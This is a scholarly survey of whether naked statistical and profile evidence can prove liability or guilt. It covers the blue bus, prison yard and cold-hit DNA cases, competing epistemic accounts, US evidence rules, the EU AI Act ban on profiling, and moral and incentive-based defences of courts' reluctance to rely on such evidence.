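Duncan Pritchard's alternative to sensitivity is safety, which requires that the court could not easily have made a mistake. Melchior calls a method safe if, in the nearest worlds where it indicates that a claim is true, the claim is true. Safety depends only on worlds close to our own, whereas sensitivity depends on worlds where the defendant is innocent, however remote they are.

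Winning a lottery is very improbable, but it is still a close possibility because only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently. A red bus could just as easily have been the one on the road that night, so a verdict based on the fleet share is unsafe. Pritchard thinks much more would have to change for the witness to be wrong. For example, the Red Bus Company might have painted one of its buses blue to make trouble for its rival. The DNA match is probably safe too if the profile is so rare that nobody else has it, because a mistake would then require a person who does not exist. If a few other people do share the profile, the cold hit looks more like the lottery.

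Fratantonio tests this account with a witness called Hally, who is prone to colour hallucinations without knowing it. Nobody in court has any reason to doubt her. On this account, her testimony is unsafe because she could easily have been wrong, so the company should win, but the court cannot discover this. Pritchard could reply that the standard depends on which mistakes people would ordinarily regard as remote. Fratantonio then imagines a judge who has just watched a film with an Italian villain and cannot help suspecting that a witness called Mario is lying. To this judge, a mistake seems close, so a standard of proof that depended on such impressions would give the judge's prejudice legal force.

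Melchior has a different objection, that some worthless evidence is safe. If a witness would accuse the defendant no matter what, her testimony is safe whenever the defendant's innocence happens to be a remote possibility. Her testimony is never sensitive, because she would have made the same accusation if the defendant were innocent.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Martin Smith's account, which he applied to criminal trials in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), uses normality instead of nearness. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. Suppose 80 per cent of the buses are blue and the rest are red. If a red bus caused the crash, nothing needs explaining, since one bus in five is red. But if a witness said the bus was blue and it was actually red, there must be some explanation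 for her error, such as that she was lying or the street lights distorted the colours.

Fratantonio doubts that witnesses differ from buses in this way. Psychologists have studied false memories and mistaken identifications for decades, and an accuracy figure of 80 per cent already takes those errors into account, so a court could perhaps say that a mistaken witness was simply one of the 20 per cent. Smith has an answer, which Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, illustrates with a table that looks light red but turns out not to be. People would expect a specific explanation, such as a red lamp or tinted glasses, and would not be satisfied to hear that appearances sometimes mislead. Smith's answer seems right about how people react to errors of perception, but it is less clear why a court should care whether an error has such an explanation, since the losing party suffers just as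 much either way.

Smith is stricter than most about DNA evidence. According to Ross, Smith holds that a match alone does not provide normic support, because unrelated people sometimes match and such a match needs no special explanation. That would rule out a conviction on the cold hit, however rare the profile. Marcello Di Bello objects that the same reasoning would exclude fingerprints and other evidence that can be wrong in well-understood ways.

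Blome-Tillmann (2020) argued that some statistics do provide normic support. In his example, the organizers of a bullfight sue Luis, a 22-year-old politics student whom cameras recorded in the crowd. Only 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid, and anti-bullfighting activists have claimed responsibility for the gatecrashing. Among people aged 20 to 25, 86 per cent disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. Luis's presence makes sense if he gatecrashed as a protester, but needs explaining if he paid. The figures therefore normically support his liability, yet it seems wrong to hold him liable because of what other students think.

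One response is that although an innocent explanation for Luis's presence would be harder to find, his innocence would not necessarily need more explanation. Silva strengthens the example to answer this. In his version, Luis's family has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. The guards know all their faces and nearly always turn them away, and the family's representative then nearly always breaks in. Luis has never attended before. If he bought a ticket, somebody would have to explain how he got past the guards. Silva concludes that the family's record does provide normic support, and that Smith's condition needs changing.

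The new condition concerns what Silva calls goal-directed dispositions, which are part of something's working properly. Examples are a heart's disposition to pump blood and a person's disposition to do what she has chosen to do. A claim is proved if it is probable enough and its normic support comes from knowledge of a goal-directed disposition. A police officer who saw someone climb the fence can prove the claim because she has a disposition to recognize what is in front of her, and a camera can because its function is to record accurately. In the prison yard case, nobody knows anything about Jones's own dispositions. Luis has at most a disposition to become like his relatives, which is not enough.

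The repair lets in evidence that many courts would keep out. Silva accepts that a prisoner's history of attacking guards could support the claim that he joined in this attack. In another of his examples, a watch disappears from a shop whose only visitors were Jack, a serial shoplifter, and Jane, who has never stolen anything. Jack's record supports the claim that he took the watch. Silva answers that his condition applies only to admissible evidence, and that courts often exclude evidence of character. But then a separate rule protects Jack, and Silva's condition does not explain why that rule should exist. The condition is also hard to apply to the cold hit. A laboratory test has a function, as a camera does, but the test has not malfunctioned when two people happen to share a profile.

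### Possibilities a court has to rule out

Georgi Gardiner defines the standard of proof entirely in terms of relevant alternatives. On her account, evidence proves a claim to a given legal standard only if it rules out every alternative that is relevant at that standard. A more demanding standard requires the evidence to rule out more remote alternatives as well. In the bus case, the obvious alternative is that the bus was red, and the fleet share does not rule that out.

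But the witness's testimony is also compatible with a red bus, since she may have lied or misremembered. Fratantonio argues that these are such ordinary ways for testimony to be false that a court can hardly call them irrelevant. Gardiner could reply that the evidence is what the witness reported, that the bus was blue, rather than the fact that she said so. A red bus would then be incompatible with the evidence. But then it would be hard to explain why defendants have a right to cross-examine witnesses, which tests whether their testimony is true. Sensitivity, which Gardiner herself has linked to relevant alternatives, offers a better reply. The witness would probably have said "red" if the bus had been red, so her testimony addresses that alternative.

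Gardiner leaves open what makes an alternative relevant. If it is the alternative's probability, her account risks becoming the threshold view, and if it is something else, she needs to say what. Whether a cold hit is sufficient proof depends entirely on this, because the only question is whether a court may ignore the possibility of a coincidental match. Since relevance varies with the standard of proof, the same match could be enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

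On Sarah Moss's account, a court must know that a defendant is guilty to convict him, and must know that he is probably liable to find him liable in a civil case. Knowledge requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, which are those it is reasonable to consider. In the standard examples, one of these is that the defendant is an exception to the statistic. When a spectator at the rodeo insists that he is not just anybody, he raises the possibility that he is "an individual, not represented by features of the group to which he belongs" (Moss, quoted by Melchior). The court has to consider this possibility, and the attendance figures do not rule it out. Similarly, the fleet share does not rule out that Red Bus caused this crash.

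In civil cases, this account has the surprising result that the court does not know that Blue Bus is probably liable, even though both sides agree that the probability is 80 per cent. The duty to consider exceptions also needs a limit, because any witness's report may be an exception to the rule that such witnesses are accurate. Moss limits the duty by setting aside unreasonable doubts, but this brings back the original puzzle of whether a doubt about an honest witness is less reasonable than a doubt about a fleet share.

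Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, raises a different objection to Moss. Nobody can know something false, so on her account a court that convicts an innocent person has always misapplied the standard of proof, even if the evidence was overwhelming and nobody could have known it was misleading. Moss accepts that such a conviction violates the objective rule, but adds that the jurors followed a rule suited to the evidence they had and may be blameless. The problem is smaller in civil cases, because one can know that somebody is probably liable even if that person turns out not to be.

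Pardo thinks that Moss and Gardiner both ask too much in civil cases. The balance of probabilities is meant to divide the risk of error about equally. A claimant whose story is better than the defendant's should therefore win, even if the court cannot rule out every alternative or does not know the probability. The same standard applies to some defences that the accused must prove in a criminal trial, so raising it can also hurt the accused.

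### Belief that survives new information

Günther lowers the requirement from knowledge to rational belief. He begins with a problem for the view that a high enough probability justifies belief. In the prison yard, each of the hundred prisoners is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. A court that believed every claim with that probability would believe each prisoner guilty. It would also be certain that one of them is innocent, which contradicts the other hundred beliefs taken together.

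To avoid this, Günther uses a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb in which rational belief needs a stably high probability. A claim A is stable if

P(A | B) > 1/2

for every proposition B that is compatible with A and has a probability above zero. In other words, A stays more likely than not whatever one learns, short of something that contradicts it. A rational person believes the claims that follow from some stable claim. Each standard of proof adds a minimum probability, for example 0.9 in a criminal trial.

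Jones's guilt is not stable. Suppose the court learns that the innocent prisoner is either Jones or a man called Brown. Each was equally likely to be the innocent one, so the probability that Jones is guilty falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2,

which is not more than one half. With a witness who makes Jones's guilt 99 per cent probable, Günther counts just two possibilities, that the witness is right about Jones and that she is wrong. Nothing the court could learn at this level of detail is compatible with Jones's guilt and makes it less likely than 0.99. The court may therefore believe the witness and convict.

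The probability of guilt is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how one divides the possibilities. In the blue bus case, if the possibilities are "Blue Bus did it" and "Red Bus did it", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the company's liability is stable and the fleet share is enough to establish it. But each bus could instead be a separate possibility. If a town has eight blue buses and two red ones, all equally likely to have caused the crash, and the court learns that it was either one particular blue bus or one of the red ones, it should put the probability that the bus was blue at 1/3. The company's liability is then unstable, and the driver loses.

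Julia Staffel had already raised two related objections to Leitgeb's theory. In a case Günther adapts from her, exactly one of four people gatecrashed a football match. The only evidence is where they sat, which gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 of being the gatecrasher. The claim that the person with a probability of 0.6 did it is stable, so Leitgeb's theory allows a court to believe it on the basis of seating statistics. Günther accepts this result. He counts evidence as purely statistical only when it makes all the possibilities equally likely, and the seating evidence does not. His position is consistent, but most people who distrust statistical evidence wanted to keep the judgment that a court should not believe someone guilty on evidence like this.

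Staffel's other objection is that irrelevant details can destroy a belief. Suppose the court also considers a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the match. The possibility that the first person did it now splits into two, one with heads and one with tails, each with a probability of 0.3. If the court rules out the combination of that person and heads, the probability that the same person did it with tails is

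0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7,

so the belief is no longer stable. Günther replies that a sensible court would not think about the coin. This is surely true of coins, but his theory then needs a way to tell which possibilities are relevant, which Gardiner's account also lacks. The cold hit causes less trouble. Even if every person in the country is a separate possibility, the claim that the defendant was the attacker stays stable as long as its probability is above one half.

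### The best explanation

Ron Allen and Michael Pardo reject the view of evidence that produces the puzzle. They argue that courts compare the two sides' explanations, a theory they call relative plausibility. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins, but in a criminal case, a plausible innocent explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's is better.

Pardo argues that the blue bus case is then no paradox. It seems like one only if the company's market share measures the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof is a probability above one half, and he denies both. He thinks the example gives too little information to decide the case. A real court would still have to decide it, and if neither explanation is better, the driver loses because she has the burden of proof. A witness's testimony that she saw a blue bus needs explaining, and a good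 explanation is that she did see one. A DNA match also needs explaining, and the defence in *Nelson* offered an explanation that did not rely on coincidence.

The fleet share may not leave the two explanations equally good. Pardo says that courts consider how well an explanation fits with background knowledge, which includes the fact that most local buses are blue. Edward Cheng (2012) avoids this difficulty by making the comparison depend only on the likelihood ratio. As Ross describes Cheng's rule, the claimant wins a civil case if the evidence is more probable on the claimant's story than on the defendant's. The fleet share is equally probable on both, so the ratio is 1 and the claimant loses. But the rule ignores base rates completely. In Bar-Hillel's cab problem, it would hold the Green company liable on the word of a witness who is probably wrong.

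Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that Allen and Pardo's view does not compete with probability theory, because the two answer different questions. Someone can describe a computer program as sorting numbers from low to high without saying what procedure it uses. Similarly, Allen and Pardo describe the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory provides a procedure for doing it. Lazic relies on the physicist Richard Cox's result that any measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency conditions must obey the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds.

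If Lazic is right, the paradox comes back. With prior odds taken from the fleet share, the driver's explanation is four times as plausible as the company's, and the driver should win. Lazic also says that equal prior odds are often appropriate in legal cases. If the court starts from equal odds and gives the fleet share no weight, the two explanations are equally plausible and the driver loses. Probability theory gives the right answer for either starting point, but it does not determine whether a court may start from the fleet share.

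### Where the accounts agree

The table shows whether each kind of evidence would be enough on its own. It assumes that the witness is credible, that the bus case is civil and the assault case criminal, and that the attacker certainly left the DNA. The entries for the witness are the verdicts each account is meant to give, several of which Fratantonio disputes.

| Account | Fleet share | Eyewitness | DNA match |
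|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes, unless a coincidental match is a relevant alternative |
| Safety | No | Yes | Probably, if nobody else has the profile |
| Normic support | No | Yes | No |
| Goal-directed normic support | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Relevant alternatives | No | Yes | Only if the court may ignore a coincidental match |
| Knowledge | No | Yes | Only if a coincidental match is an unreasonable doubt |
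| Stable belief | Yes if the possibilities are companies, no if they are single buses | Yes | Yes |
| Best explanation | No, because neither explanation is better | Yes, unless the company has a better explanation | Yes, unless there is a plausible innocent explanation |

The accounts agree most clearly about the prison yard, where every prisoner is equally likely to be the exception. None of them supports convicting Jones. They are also all meant to allow a court to find a company liable on the word of a credible witness whom nobody has discredited. Criminal cases are less straightforward, since Scots law does not allow a conviction on a single witness's testimony. These shared verdicts are the fairest standard for a language model, which should decline to convict Jones on the 99 per cent figure and should accept the witness in the bus case. A model that refused to convict on a cold hit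 would agree with Smith and disagree with Thomson, so we would have to settle which of them is right before calling the refusal a mistake. Even the verdict on Jones is uncontested only among people who think the courts' reluctance is justified, because a consistent defender of the threshold view would convict him.

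## Does belonging to a high-crime group show guilt of a particular crime?

Real cases that a language model helps with will seldom resemble the prison yard, where the number of guilty people is known. But they will often include the information that the accused is a young man with a conviction for burglary. A model that has learned crime statistics from its training text could treat him as more likely to be guilty because of his age, sex and record, even if neither side has offered any statistics. Such information is profile evidence, meaning evidence that a person has stable traits found more often among people who commit a type of crime.

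Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, count traits as profile evidence only if they have a plausible causal link to the crime. A criminal record may have such a link to burglary, but standing in a particular yard on the day of an attack has no such link to violence, so they do not count the prison yard or the gatecrasher case as profile evidence. For the same reason, a man who walks down a street where everyone else sells drugs does not fit a drug dealer's profile just by being there.

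Most scholars agree that a profile cannot prove guilt by itself. Many think it can strengthen a case, and some think it can be more informative than eyewitness testimony. Di Bello and colleagues deny that it is evidence of guilt at all. Their argument uses only ordinary probability, unlike most knowledge-based accounts, so even defenders of the threshold view have to answer it.

### Why a profile looks like strong evidence

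In their main example, prior offenders commit 80 per cent of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1 per cent of the population. The police suspect a man with a record. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the burglar would have a record, divided by the probability that an innocent person would:

0.80 / 0.01 = 80.

(The figure for the whole population can stand in for the figure among the innocent, because so few people are burglars.)

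A ratio of 80 by itself does not make guilt probable. Suppose the area has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 have a record. Before anyone looks at records, each adult has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having committed a given burglary. If there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the 1,000 did it, each of them has a chance of 0.8 / 1,000, or 1 in 1,250. That is 80 times as high as before, but still only 0.08 per cent. In the prison yard, by contrast, the statistic alone makes Jones's guilt 99 per cent probable.

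A profile is useful mainly in combination with other evidence. If a matching shoe size had already raised the probability of the man's guilt to one half, or even odds, his record would raise the odds to 80 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

Di Bello and colleagues take their second example from *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994), an Eighth Circuit drug case. The defendants were Hmong, members of an ethnic group from Southeast Asia. According to the paper, people of Hmong ancestry were involved in 95 per cent of smuggling cases in Minneapolis and made up 6 per cent of its population. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.06, or about 15. If the other evidence put the probability of the defendants' guilt at 50 per cent, their ancestry would raise it to more than 90 per cent. Few people would be comfortable with a conviction on this basis, and Di Bello and colleagues try to show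 that the discomfort reflects a real error in the reasoning.

### Some burglary, or this burglary

According to Di Bello and colleagues, the error is to confuse the generic hypothesis that the defendant has committed, or will commit, some crime of this type with the specific hypothesis that the defendant committed the crime in the indictment. A criminal court normally has to decide the specific hypothesis, and evidence is probative (helps to prove guilt) only if it makes that hypothesis more probable. They argue that a profile does this minimally or not at all.

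The dispute is about the top half of the likelihood ratio, which is now the probability that the person who committed this particular burglary has a record. The bottom half, the probability that someone innocent of this burglary has a record, is still about 1 per cent. There are two tempting ways to estimate the top half. One is to reason that a record is a lasting feature of a person and a burglary is a single event, so the burglary has no bearing on whether the person has a record. The top half would then also be 1 per cent, and the ratio would be 1. The other is to assume that this burglary is like burglaries in general, which gives 80 per cent and the original ratio of 80.

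Di Bello and colleagues reject both estimates. Burglaries differ in place, time and method, and different kinds of burglary attract different kinds of burglar. Their appendix imagines four equally common kinds. Among those who burgle wealthy areas by day, 40 per cent have a prior conviction. The figure is 70 per cent for wealthy areas at night, 90 per cent for poor areas by day and 95 per cent for poor areas at night. The average is

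(0.40 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 ≈ 0.74,

which gives a generic likelihood ratio of 74. If the crime took place in a wealthy area by day, the specific ratio is only 0.40 / 0.01, or 40. Someone who does not know which kind of burglary it was could not say, on their view, where between 40 and 95 per cent the right figure lies. They conclude that the specific ratio is "effectively undefined" without that information.

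They contrast profiles with case-specific evidence, which concerns a particular time and place and has a presumed causal connection with the crime. If the defendant is a young man, testimony that a young man ran from the burgled house makes his guilt more likely. On their account, statistics showing that young men commit more burglaries than older men don't make his guilt more likely, even though both pieces of evidence point to the same trait and neither singles him out. This distinction explains how they can agree with Schauer that all evidence relies on generalizations and still object to profiles.

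None of this explains why a court should acquit Jones. His presence in the yard is a fact about one time and place, and it makes him very likely to be guilty of this attack. Profile evidence and naked statistical evidence therefore need separate explanations, and a model could handle one well and the other badly.

### Does not knowing the details make the ratio unknown?

One reply is that someone who does not know what kind of burglary it was should average over the four kinds. They are equally common, so each gets a weight of one quarter, and the average is again 74 per cent. The likelihood ratio for this burglary is then 74, the same as the generic ratio. Even if burglaries differ, the average is the best estimate for one about which nothing more is known.

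Di Bello and colleagues answer with an analogy to an eyewitness who identifies someone when nobody knows the distance, the lighting, how long she looked or whether she was wearing her glasses. She may have done no better than chance. They think the court should admit that it cannot tell whether her testimony is evidence at all, rather than average over all the possible conditions.

The analogy does not support their conclusion, because it works only if her testimony might have been worthless. In the appendix, the ratio is at least 40 whatever kind of burglary it was, so a court that knew none of the details would still know that a record is strong evidence against the suspect. A closer analogy would be a witness who is very reliable in good light and fairly reliable in bad light. Her testimony would still have value if the court did not know how good the light was. A record would be irrelevant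 only if about 1 per cent of the people who commit this kind of burglary had one. That may be true of some burglaries, and if the thief used a staff key at a firm that hires nobody with a conviction, a record might even point to innocence. But a court would need some reason to think it was dealing with such a case.

The paper also moves between two claims, that the specific likelihood ratio is unknown and that it is close to 1. The difference matters because profile evidence would be irrelevant only if the ratio were 1. Di Bello and colleagues first reject the estimate that the ratio is close to 1, but later rely on it to explain why a profile does not track the truth. They want to explain how evidence can have a high likelihood ratio and yet be insensitive, since the suspect would have had a record whether or not he committed this burglary. A simpler explanation is that sensitivity depends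 on whether this man would have had a record had he been innocent, while the likelihood ratio depends on how often burglars and innocent people have records. The evidence can therefore be insensitive and still raise the probability of guilt.

Another of their examples runs into a difficulty in probability theory. Case-specific evidence makes it 50 per cent likely that the defendant committed this burglary, and further evidence establishes that he committed a burglary somewhere at some time. They say it is not clear how the second fact could raise the probability of the first. But anyone who committed this burglary has committed a burglary, so learning that he is a burglar rules out only possibilities in which he is innocent of this one. Suppose that if he did not commit this burglary, there is a 10 per cent chance that he committed another. The probability that he committed this one then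 rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

(This assumes that the court learns only that he is a burglar. If it learns instead that he committed some other, identified burglary, the effect depends on how often burglars reoffend.)

A weaker version of their argument holds. A court usually knows when and where a burglary happened, so it should use a figure for that kind of burglary, if one is available, rather than the average for all burglaries. If it could easily find out the relevant details, it has good reason to do so before relying on an average.

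The bottom half of the ratio may be a bigger problem than the top half. The 1 per cent is the share of the whole population with a record, but defendants are not a random sample of the population. If the police look first at known burglars, many of the innocent people they arrest will have records too. If half of them do, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.5, or 2, even if every guilty suspect has a record. A model that multiplied the odds by 80 would count the man's record twice, since the record had already helped to make him a suspect.

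### What American courts do with profiles

The Vue brothers' case shows how much the ratio depends on the alternatives. In 1992, officers arrested Neng and Lee Vue, who lived near Minneapolis, as they left a rented flat in Sioux Falls, about 235 miles away. An unopened parcel from Thailand, containing baskets with opium woven into them, lay in the hallway. The brothers said they had rented the flat for another brother and two of his friends, Ai and Bee Vang, and that the Vangs had arranged for the parcel. A customs supervisor testified that he would "estimate 95 percent" of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people. The Eighth Circuit's opinion does not give the Hmong share of the population.

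The Vues said that the Vangs were also immigrants from Laos. If the Vangs were Hmong too, the 95 per cent figure fitted the defence's account as well as the prosecution's, and its likelihood ratio on whether the Vues or the Vangs were the smugglers would have been about 1 rather than 15. The supervisor was also describing only cases that his office had identified or investigated, which may not have been typical of all smuggling.

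The appeal judges thought the evidence was sufficient to convict the brothers, but reversed the convictions because of the testimony about Hmong smugglers. They held that the testimony invited the jury to weigh the defendants' racial and cultural background, and violated their rights to due process and equal protection. The court did not decide whether such testimony is irrelevant or merely too prejudicial, the question Di Bello and colleagues address. The court's constitutional objection would apply even if the statistic had been accurate and informative.

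A criminal record falls under a different rule. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023). Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Di Bello and colleagues think profiles fail this test because generic guilt is rarely in dispute. But a ratio of 40 for the specific burglary would easily pass.

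Rule 404 usually keeps such evidence out. It forbids using a person's character, or other crimes, to show that the person acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. Silva relies on this kind of separate rule to protect Jack, the serial shoplifter. Courts may still admit evidence of other crimes for a different purpose, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or the culprit's identity. A defendant may also offer evidence of good character, which the prosecution can then rebut.

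The committee that drafted the rule wrote that its basis "lies more in history and experience than in logic", and did not claim that character is irrelevant. It quoted a California law reform body's view that character evidence "is of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial", because it tempts people to reward the good and punish the bad regardless of what happened. If the burglary figures are realistic, "slight" understates the probative value of a criminal record, and the justification for the rule must depend more on the risk of prejudice.

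American law does not apply the ban consistently. In 1994, Congress adopted special rules for evidence of similar crimes in sexual assault and child molestation cases. The Federal Evidence Review's *Advisory Committee Notes FRE 412 413 414 415* record that it did so outside the usual rule-making process. *Character Assassination* reports that courts admit evidence of other misdeeds in criminal trials every day under the part of Rule 404 that allows it for purposes other than proving character. The rule also does not cover ethnicity or age, which are not traits of character, so an instruction to ignore character would not stop a model from relying on them.

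### Predicting crimes and proving them

Courts are more willing to use profiles when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge may consider the defendant's record, age, employment and drug use, and some judges use a score calculated from such factors. (Judges have also used such scores in sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.) Di Bello and colleagues suggest that courts accept profiles at bail hearings partly because the question there is generic: how likely is the defendant to commit some offence if released? Statistics about people with similar histories bear directly on that risk. At trial, the judge or jury has to decide who committed one past crime, for which there may be witnesses and traces.

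This explanation fits the difference between bail and trial without depending on the stronger claim that profiles are irrelevant at trial, but it is incomplete. A bail decision does not declare anyone guilty, although it can put an innocent person in jail for months. The law forbids racial profiling at bail hearings too, even though the question there is just as generic.

The European Union restricts profiling in the setting where Di Bello and colleagues find it least troubling. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The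 ban has applied since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the ban's wording.

Under the European Commission's interpretation of the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, applying a profile of past offenders to a new person counts as profiling. A police system that predicted terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would probably be illegal. Adding a token fact would not make it legal, because any further elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. In the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states said that they lacked concrete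 cases for judging how well the bans work. The rules on enforcing the bans began to apply only in August 2026.

The ban's rationale is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen has examined a similar idea, a person's claim to be treated as an individual. The rationale differs from the objection that profiles lack evidential value, since a profile could predict crime quite well and still be illegal as the only basis for a prediction.

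The exemption is broad. The European Commission's examples of permitted systems include a risk tool that helps a judge decide whether to order pretrial detention for someone accused of a serious crime. The tool learns from the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Most of these are profile traits, but the Commission treats the judge's decision as resting on facts linked to a crime.

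The ban in Article 5(1)(d) would mostly not apply to a language model that advised on guilt at trial. The Commission reads the ban as covering future crimes and crimes that may be under way, whereas a trial concerns a past crime. A trial would also normally involve some objective evidence linking the defendant to the crime. The ban would therefore probably not stop a model from combining a matching shoe size with the defendant's criminal record and reporting that he was 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

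## Are the reasons for the rule moral or practical, or is it a mistake?

Even if statistics cannot give a court knowledge, it may still be right to act on them. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask readers to choose the criminal justice system under which their own children will live. System A convicts only when the court knows the accused is guilty. System B has no such rule, but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. If they are right, either the courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone needs a different defence, based on how verdicts affect people's behaviour or on what the state owes defendants, or it has no good defence.

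### Verdicts that the public can accept

Nesson, who devised the prison yard example, defended the rule in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985). According to Krauss's summary in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Nesson argued that the public has to be able to treat a verdict as a conclusion about what happened, and a conviction based on the 99 per cent figure looks more like a statement about the odds. On this view, courts should refuse to convict Jones, even if this makes their verdicts less accurate overall. Tribe had made a related point in 1971, finding "something intrinsically immoral" in condemning a man while telling oneself that there is a one in twenty chance he is innocent.

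Public acceptance can also be a reason to allow statistical evidence. Ross points out that the public would have thought it unjust if courts had thrown out every asbestos and DES claim. If the public distrusts base rates because it misunderstands probability, a court that follows public opinion repeats the mistake. Tribe's one-in-twenty chance of error is just as large when the evidence comes from an eyewitness and nobody has calculated it. A court could satisfy Nesson by keeping the number secret, but that would protect the reputation of its verdicts without protecting defendants.

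### What a person gains by obeying the law

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher base their own defence of the rule on the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his record is already fixed, so a court that convicts people on their records gives him little reason to hold back. Enoch and colleagues apply this argument to base rates. The law should give each person a reason to obey it, and the threat of punishment does so only if obeying makes punishment less likely. Because one person's choice hardly affects a base rate, convicting people on base rates gives them almost no reason to obey.

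The deterrent can be written as

penalty × (chance of conviction if he offends − chance of conviction if he does not).

Suppose that 98 of the other 99 prisoners will attack the guard whatever Jones does, and that the penalty is ten years. If Jones joins in, 99 of the 100 prisoners are guilty, and if he stays out, 98 are. A court that convicts on any base rate above 95 per cent will convict him either way, so the deterrent is

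10 × (1 − 1) = 0 years.

Now suppose that the court relies only on a witness who watches Jones and reports correctly 99 per cent of the time, whatever he does. The deterrent is then

10 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 9.8 years.

Even with a witness who is right only 80 per cent of the time, the deterrent would be six years. Under the statistical rule, Jones's choice would matter only if the court's threshold were between 98 and 99 per cent, and he could hardly count on that.

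Enoch and colleagues give sensitivity no legal value of its own, but the formula also shows why it is useful on this account. The term after the minus sign is the chance that the court convicts Jones if he is innocent. An insensitive rule makes this term as large as the one before it, so the difference is zero. Enoch and colleagues repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that incentives justify the rule against guilt by statistics alone. Dahlman (2020), in *Naked statistical evidence and incentives for lawful conduct*, compares several solutions to the puzzle and also settles on incentives.

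Enoch and colleagues concede that real incentives are more complicated. An honest spectator at a rodeo might keep a ticket as proof, and a gatecrasher might end up on video. Sometimes no crime will happen unless a particular person commits it, and then obeying the law does protect him. Evidence of motive is harder to explain on their account, because a motive usually exists before the crime, yet few people object to courts using it. Ross doubts that cases like the prison yard are common enough to influence anyone's behaviour, and asks why the problem should matter if they are not.

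In the bus case, by contrast, the argument favours relying on statistics. Suppose that nobody ever sees the colour of the bus. If courts refuse to rely on the fleet share, neither company pays damages, so neither saves any by driving more carefully. If courts always hold Blue Bus liable, it saves the full damages for every accident it prevents. That gives Blue Bus a reason to take care, which is an improvement even though Red Bus still has none. If courts instead divided the damages in proportion to fleets of 80 and 20 per cent, Blue Bus would save 80 per cent of the damages for each accident it prevented, and Red Bus would save 20 per cent.

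Enoch and colleagues leave the effect on companies open. Enoch and Fisher later proposed that the admissibility of statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, focus on civil cases. They note that a legal system could be bad if it encouraged bad behaviour, even if it reliably penalized only lawbreakers.

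### Respect for the individual

David Wasserman argued in 1991 that statistical verdicts fail to respect a person's autonomy. In his view, people are free to act differently from others like them, and a court ignores that freedom when it infers what a defendant did from what others do, even though it holds him responsible for his own choice. According to Krauss, Wasserman objected only to inferences from "the frequency of similar conduct", so his objection does not apply to fingerprints. Amit Pundik, who has reworked the argument, sees a contradiction in such verdicts because the court treats the defendant's act as free when it blames him, but as the product of outside causes when it infers the act from other people's behaviour.

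As Ross and Pundik observe, the defendant may be a company, and it is not obvious that a multinational is owed this kind of respect. The fleet share also describes only how many buses a company runs, not anyone's conduct. The argument fits the prison yard case better, but even there, predicting a choice does not deny that it is free, just as someone who expects a friend to keep a promise still thinks the friend could break it.

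In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) looks for a better account of the right to be treated as an individual. Jorgensen argues that it cannot be a right to personalized decisions, because an algorithm with enough data can tailor a prediction very closely to one person. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen finds this plausible but incomplete, since it does not explain what is wrong with using statistics to sentence someone after a conviction, and so would have given Shonubi no ground for complaint.

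Jorgensen herself proposes that people have a claim to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On her view, the state may not treat "wrongdoing by some as justification for imposing extra costs on others". It may use statistical predictions only if people can find out which traits count against them and can deliberately avoid having those traits. Any burdens they cannot avoid must be fairly shared, or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She concludes that this rules out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, but might allow their use against white-collar crime. An honest spectator at the rodeo could avoid the risk of a false verdict only by staying at home, and would therefore be burdened by other people's cheating, while Jones could not avoid the risk at all because he could not leave the yard.

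Ordinary evidence imposes unchosen burdens too. An innocent man who looks like a robber may have to stand trial because of someone else's crime. One reply is that almost anybody might resemble a robber, whereas crime statistics count against the same groups repeatedly.

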